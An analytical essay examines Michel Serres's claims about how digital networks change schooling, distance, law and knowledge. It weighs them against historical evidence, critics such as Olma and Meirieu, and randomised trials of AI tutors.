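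## What the digital medium does to schools, distance and law

In 1997 Serres told Quebec teachers that if they were not already practising the new way of teaching in their everyday work, they would be tomorrow, if only out of necessity. He expected schools to change long before anybody knew what people would invent with their freed minds, because he thought a main reason for building schools had disappeared.

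### Scarce knowledge and the places that held it

Serres started from the word "pedagogy", which he took to combine the Greek words for a child and a journey. (The original *paidagogos* was the slave who walked a boy to school.) For most of history, he said, knowledge was rare, and anybody who wanted it had to cross a kind of desert to reach one of the few places that had it. Libraries concentrated books, classes concentrated pupils, and cities concentrated universities. In his 1998 article, Serres described the school as a messenger service that had enjoyed the best routes, loyal messengers and a regulated code since the Greeks.

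Serres said that a concept does the same job as a university, because both gather scattered things in one place and save people from going round them all. He thought this gathering emptied the surrounding country, so schools and libraries helped create the scarcity that made people travel to them.

With computer networks, Serres said, people had gone from the desert to a glut, and would have to reverse habits of mind built up over thousands of years. Learners now need to sort through what is there. He was blunter in his 2011 speech, where he asked what teachers should pass on and how, and answered that knowledge was already all over the web, so in a sense it had already been passed on. He later applied the idea beyond schools, telling Abiteboul and Dowek that concentration was giving way to distribution everywhere, and that cryptocurrencies were replacing central bank money.

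The argument holds only if schools existed mainly because knowledge was scarce, and the history of printing suggests they did not. Printed books made knowledge far less scarce, yet the Jesuits, founded in 1540, were running several hundred colleges by the early seventeenth century. France made primary schooling compulsory in 1882, when books were cheaper than ever. Schools also make children practise, keep them to a timetable, certify what they have learned and look after them while their parents work, none of which a search engine does.

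Serres thought universities were especially exposed to digital technology. In *Michel Serres*, an interview from about 2013 with the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist, he said that online courses were "taking over" and that universities no longer needed to be concentrated in one place. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found in *The MOOC Pivot* (2019) that only about 3% of the people who enrolled in Harvard and MIT's free online courses in 2017–18 finished. Many of the others probably just wanted to look around, so the figure understates what they got from the courses, but it doesn't suggest that the courses were replacing universities.

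The school closures of 2020 were a harsher test. Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen, in *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), compared the test results of about 350,000 Dutch primary pupils before and after eight weeks of lessons at home. Although the Netherlands had some of the best broadband coverage in the world, the pupils lost about a fifth of a school year's progress, roughly the time the schools were shut. Those with less educated parents lost up to 60% more than the others. This was unplanned emergency teaching, but I still find the result hard to reconcile with the idea that the school building mattered mainly because the knowledge was inside it.

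### Teaching from the question

Serres also wanted to change the direction of teaching, which had always run from those who know to those who do not or, in economic terms, from supply to demand. He compared it to a chain with an upstream and a downstream end. Television had not changed this, since its stars talk to an audience that cannot answer. On the web, he thought, nobody is upstream of anybody else, and the person with the question can start the exchange. He called this the real Copernican revolution in teaching and hoped it might cure pupils' lack of interest, which he considered the most serious problem teachers face.

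He admitted this was utopian and defended it with the history of the vote. When everybody first got the right to vote, opponents complained that the ignorant would count for as much as the wise. But a person with a vote has a reason to find things out, so the vote itself was a way of teaching. Serres wondered whether learners should have a similar right to vote or express a wish about what they are taught.

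French history counts against Serres's comparison. Men got the vote in 1848, and a generation later the republic made their children go to school and set the curriculum, so it met the voters' need for knowledge by increasing supply. Plato raised another difficulty in the *Meno* when he asked how people can look for something if they do not know what it is. A ten-year-old who has never heard of fractions will not ask to learn them. Serres's wording allows a milder proposal, because he said that teachers should listen to the demand "peut-être à un moment" (perhaps at some point). A teacher can start with a pupil's question about sharing a pizza and use it to introduce fractions, as many already do.

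Serres was also too quick to say that the web has no upstream. Most people take their questions to a search engine or a chatbot, and the few companies that run these decide which answers come first.

### A space without distances

In mathematics, a space is metric if any two of its points have a numerical distance between them. That distance is zero only from a point to itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point never makes it shorter. Topologists ignore distances and consider only which points are in each other's neighbourhood, so they can stretch a map like a sheet of rubber without changing anything relevant. The London Underground map, for example, shows which stations connect but is a poor guide to how far apart they are.

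Serres held that digital technology had moved people from a metric space into a topological one. He meant that measured distance no longer matters, though the contrast makes little sense in strict mathematical terms, because every metric space already has a topology. In the 2011 speech, he said that the young reach anybody by mobile phone, any place by GPS and all knowledge through the web, and so live in a space of neighbourhoods, while their elders had lived in one of distances. He told Obrist that a horse or a plane shortens distance but that the new technologies eliminate it.

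His best illustration is the address. A postal address was a code for a point on a map, so a letter sent there missed anyone who had moved, whereas a mobile number or an email address reaches its owner anywhere. Serres had already called this extraordinary in a 1997 lecture, where he listed the kinds of distance that keep people from knowledge, though he did not use the term topology. Some people live too far away, some are too poor, some speak another language, and some are afraid of learning. He said networks could reduce several of these distances, but never all of them. The greatest is the distance between a beginner and the sciences themselves, and only austere training and sustained enthusiasm can close it.

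By 2018 Serres was describing a change in society at large. He told Abiteboul and Dowek that people used to deal with those who lived nearby, but were now neighbours of everybody they met on the network. He said it no longer made sense for France to have *départements* sized so that a rider could get from the main town to any other place in a day. When the interviewers asked whether social ties had become more intense, he said that in quantity they certainly had. He disagreed with people who describe phone users as isolated, because as a young man he had had no contact with the people beside him on the metro, whereas now he could phone somebody and was less alone.

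Some of this is plainly true, but distance still shapes whom people know. Michael Bailey and colleagues found in *Social Connectedness* (2018) that the average American Facebook user had more than 60% of their friends within 100 miles. Serres himself said that the most frequent mobile calls were from mothers to their children, who presumably live in the same house. The network connects people on opposite sides of the world, but they also use it a great deal to talk to people who live near them.

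### Robin Hood and the law

Law used to rely on addresses that correspond to places, because a court has power over a territory and needs to know where to send a summons. Without such addresses, it is unclear whose law applies, and in the Obrist interview Serres concluded that the internet was "a space of no law". He compared it to Robin Hood's forest, where travellers found that the thieves obeyed somebody. Serres noted that *robin* is an old French word for a man in a magistrate's robe, and he took Robin Hood to be the man who makes law where there is none. (The English name is only a short form of Robert.) He expected a new law to come out of the internet in the same way, completely different from the one that had organised metric space. He saw the case of Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents on American surveillance, as a collision between the two kinds of law.

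In 2000, seven years before the forum in Lille, a Paris court applied existing law to the internet by ordering the American company Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi objects. Yahoo said it could not tell where its users were, but the court's experts estimated that it could identify about 70% of the French ones from their internet addresses, and more if it also asked users where they were. The new addresses were still loosely tied to places.

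The new law that Serres predicted has partly arrived. The European Union's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, covers a company anywhere in the world if it offers goods or services to people in the Union or monitors their behaviour there. The law applies because of a relation between a company and a person, which is close to what he had in mind. But it still protects people because they are in a certain territory, and ministers and members of parliament wrote it. Internet users have also made their own rules, such as Wikipedia's editing policies and free software licences, but those licences work because ordinary courts enforce copyright.

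It is uncertain how much of this Serres told the audience in Lille. Ledru does not mention schools, distance or law. Scarcity, teaching from demand and the new addresses come from the 1997 lecture. Opinions Libres reports that the 2005 Polytechnique talk covered freedom from distance, and Serres was still developing the subject in 2011, so he probably discussed it in 2007 too. The legal argument is the hardest to date. In 1997 he warned of dirty money and crime on the web, "as always in the depths of the woods", but did not yet mention Robin Hood. He may have told the Robin Hood story before his interview with Obrist, but it is safest to date it to that interview.

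### Little Thumb and her critics

Most readers met these ideas through the character Petite Poucette. In *Eduquer au XXIe siècle*, a close variant of his 2011 speech, Serres explains that he named the young Petite Poucette and Petit Poucet because he admired how fast they typed messages with their thumbs. In the speech itself, he said that a new human had been born since the 1970s without anybody noticing. The book followed in 2012. According to the introduction to the Obrist interview, it went straight onto the French bestseller list and sold more than 100,000 copies, though almost nobody in the English-speaking world had heard of it. The Académie de Nice, the local education authority, put a summary online, *Petite poucette de Michel Serres* (2017), and its counterpart in Guadeloupe posted the speech. In it, Serres complained that the media had taken over teaching and that teachers were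 now the least heard instructors.

The book extends the argument about memory. Montaigne only had to remember where a volume stood on the shelf, which was easier than remembering what was in it. Serres writes that nobody now needs to remember even the place, because a search engine finds it. The book also describes a change in authority. Lecturers used to presume that their students knew nothing. Serres thought they should presume competence, since anybody may have looked the subject up beforehand, and he said the same of doctors and their patients. He thought students chattered in lecture halls because they already had what the lecturer was announcing.

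Serres wanted universities to mix their subjects, an idea he took from Zola's novel *Au Bonheur des Dames*. In the novel, the owner of a department store breaks up its orderly layout so that customers get lost and come across things they were not looking for, and sales soar. The cultural theorist Sebastian Olma, reviewing the book for the Institute of Network Cultures, agreed that many discoveries begin with a lucky find but asked whether anybody wanted universities to be more like shopping malls than they already are. He preferred another character, the shop assistant Denise, who studies the new store with interest but refuses to be seduced by it or its owner. Serres had asked whether we are now "damned to become intelligent". Olma replied that nobody is, and argued that students need schools that teach them to examine technology as Denise does, whereas Serres simply trusted the young to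 manage.

I think Olma is right about the shop. A student who stumbles on a theorem in a biology seminar may have no idea what it is, whereas a customer can recognise silk even next to the vegetables. The best reply is that Serres's presumption of competence leaves more time for the critical work Olma wants, because a lecturer who doesn't have to dictate the facts can spend the hour arguing about them. That only works if the students have understood what they looked up.

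French educationists doubted this. A group of them published *L'école, le numérique et la société qui vient* (School, the digital and the society to come) in the same year as *Petite Poucette*. In an extract that appeared as *La pédagogie et le numérique*, Philippe Meirieu argued that people who imagine the internet gives access to knowledge do not understand what knowing is. He held that knowing requires a concern for rigour and truth, which pupils acquire by working with a teacher. The review *À propos de l'ouvrage, L'école, le numérique et la société qui vient* (2015) reports that another contributor, the philosopher Denis Kambouchner, thought school was an archaic place and should stay one. Kambouchner was answering Stiegler, who was more enthusiastic about digital schooling than his remarks on lost know-how might suggest, but the point applies at least as well to Serres.

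Labourdette (2025) still defends Serres in *Petite Poucette 2.0*, suggesting that social networks may be the new printing press and that the powerful demonise them to survive. This repeats the analogy with printing without strengthening it, and critics of social networks can have bad motives and still be right about what endless scrolling does to attention.

### Is nearer easier?

Serres asked in 1997 whether knowledge seems hard because it is far away, and whether bringing it nearer makes it easier. "Je le crois en grande partie" (I largely believe so), he answered. An AI tutor is a favourable test of this idea, since it brings a subject to the pupil's screen and answers questions about it. Three randomised trials from 2026 gave very different results. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks with its Gemini tutor raised maths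 scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan Academy teaching site. The site brought small gains that were similar with and without an AI tutor, which pupils seldom used. At a US university, Liu and colleagues found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when they compared sections of the same course, which would move a middling student to about the 36th percentile.

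Easy access to help is therefore not enough. In Sierra Leone teachers led the sessions, while in Tennessee pupils could get help with a click but mostly didn't, which fits poorly with Serres's expectation that demand would lead. The trials differ in too many ways to prove that the teacher made the difference, but the psychologist André Tricot had given a reason to expect it. In Ludomag's *Rendre les savoirs plus accessibles avec le numérique* (2024), he treats the idea that machines would steer learning as a source of myths, and Edubref (2022), an education research bulletin, quotes his view that learning with digital tools takes more attention, autonomy and effort. The tools leave pupils to manage things that a teacher used to manage for them, and this can penalise the weakest. In Sierra Leone the stronger students gained most, whereas Serres had expected people who never mastered the old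 skills to have a head start with the new ones.

### What Serres conceded in 2018

In 2011 Serres had said that knowledge was on the web and the job of passing it on was done. By 2018 he had come closer to his critics. He told Abiteboul and Dowek that people now had immediate access to a vast amount of information, but that it was not yet knowledge. Building the missing bridge between the two, he said, was the next challenge for computing. He also used the distinction to criticize politicians. Laurent Fabius, a former prime minister, had invited him to an evening on law, much of it about the environment, where Serres found lawyers, philosophers and sociologists but no scientist. He warned Fabius that they were going to decide things they did not understand. Fabius said that they had information, and Serres replied, "You have information, but you do not have knowledge."

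The interviewers suggested that people who choose their own contacts might associate only with people like themselves. Serres agreed that they might but thought the choice a gain in freedom, and quoted Napoleon's remark that we put up with our family and choose our friends. Hoaxes, rumours and hatred worried him much more. He did not know whether false stories had decided the election of Donald Trump, and said that nobody could yet measure their effects. He attributed that election, Brexit and the rule of Putin and Erdoğan to people's fear of the coming world, for which he held computing partly responsible. *Less than you think* (2019), by Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker, reported that Americans over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites on Facebook during the 2016 campaign as the youngest adults, the generation Serres called Petite Poucette.

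Serres said that heirs of the Enlightenment like himself had perhaps trusted progress too much, and that people would have to live with false news as a consequence of universal access to information. He cited Leibniz's remark that a well-placed dissonance can make a piece of music better than perfect harmony would. The comparison is too reassuring, because no one controls whom a rumour hurts the way a composer controls where a dissonance goes.
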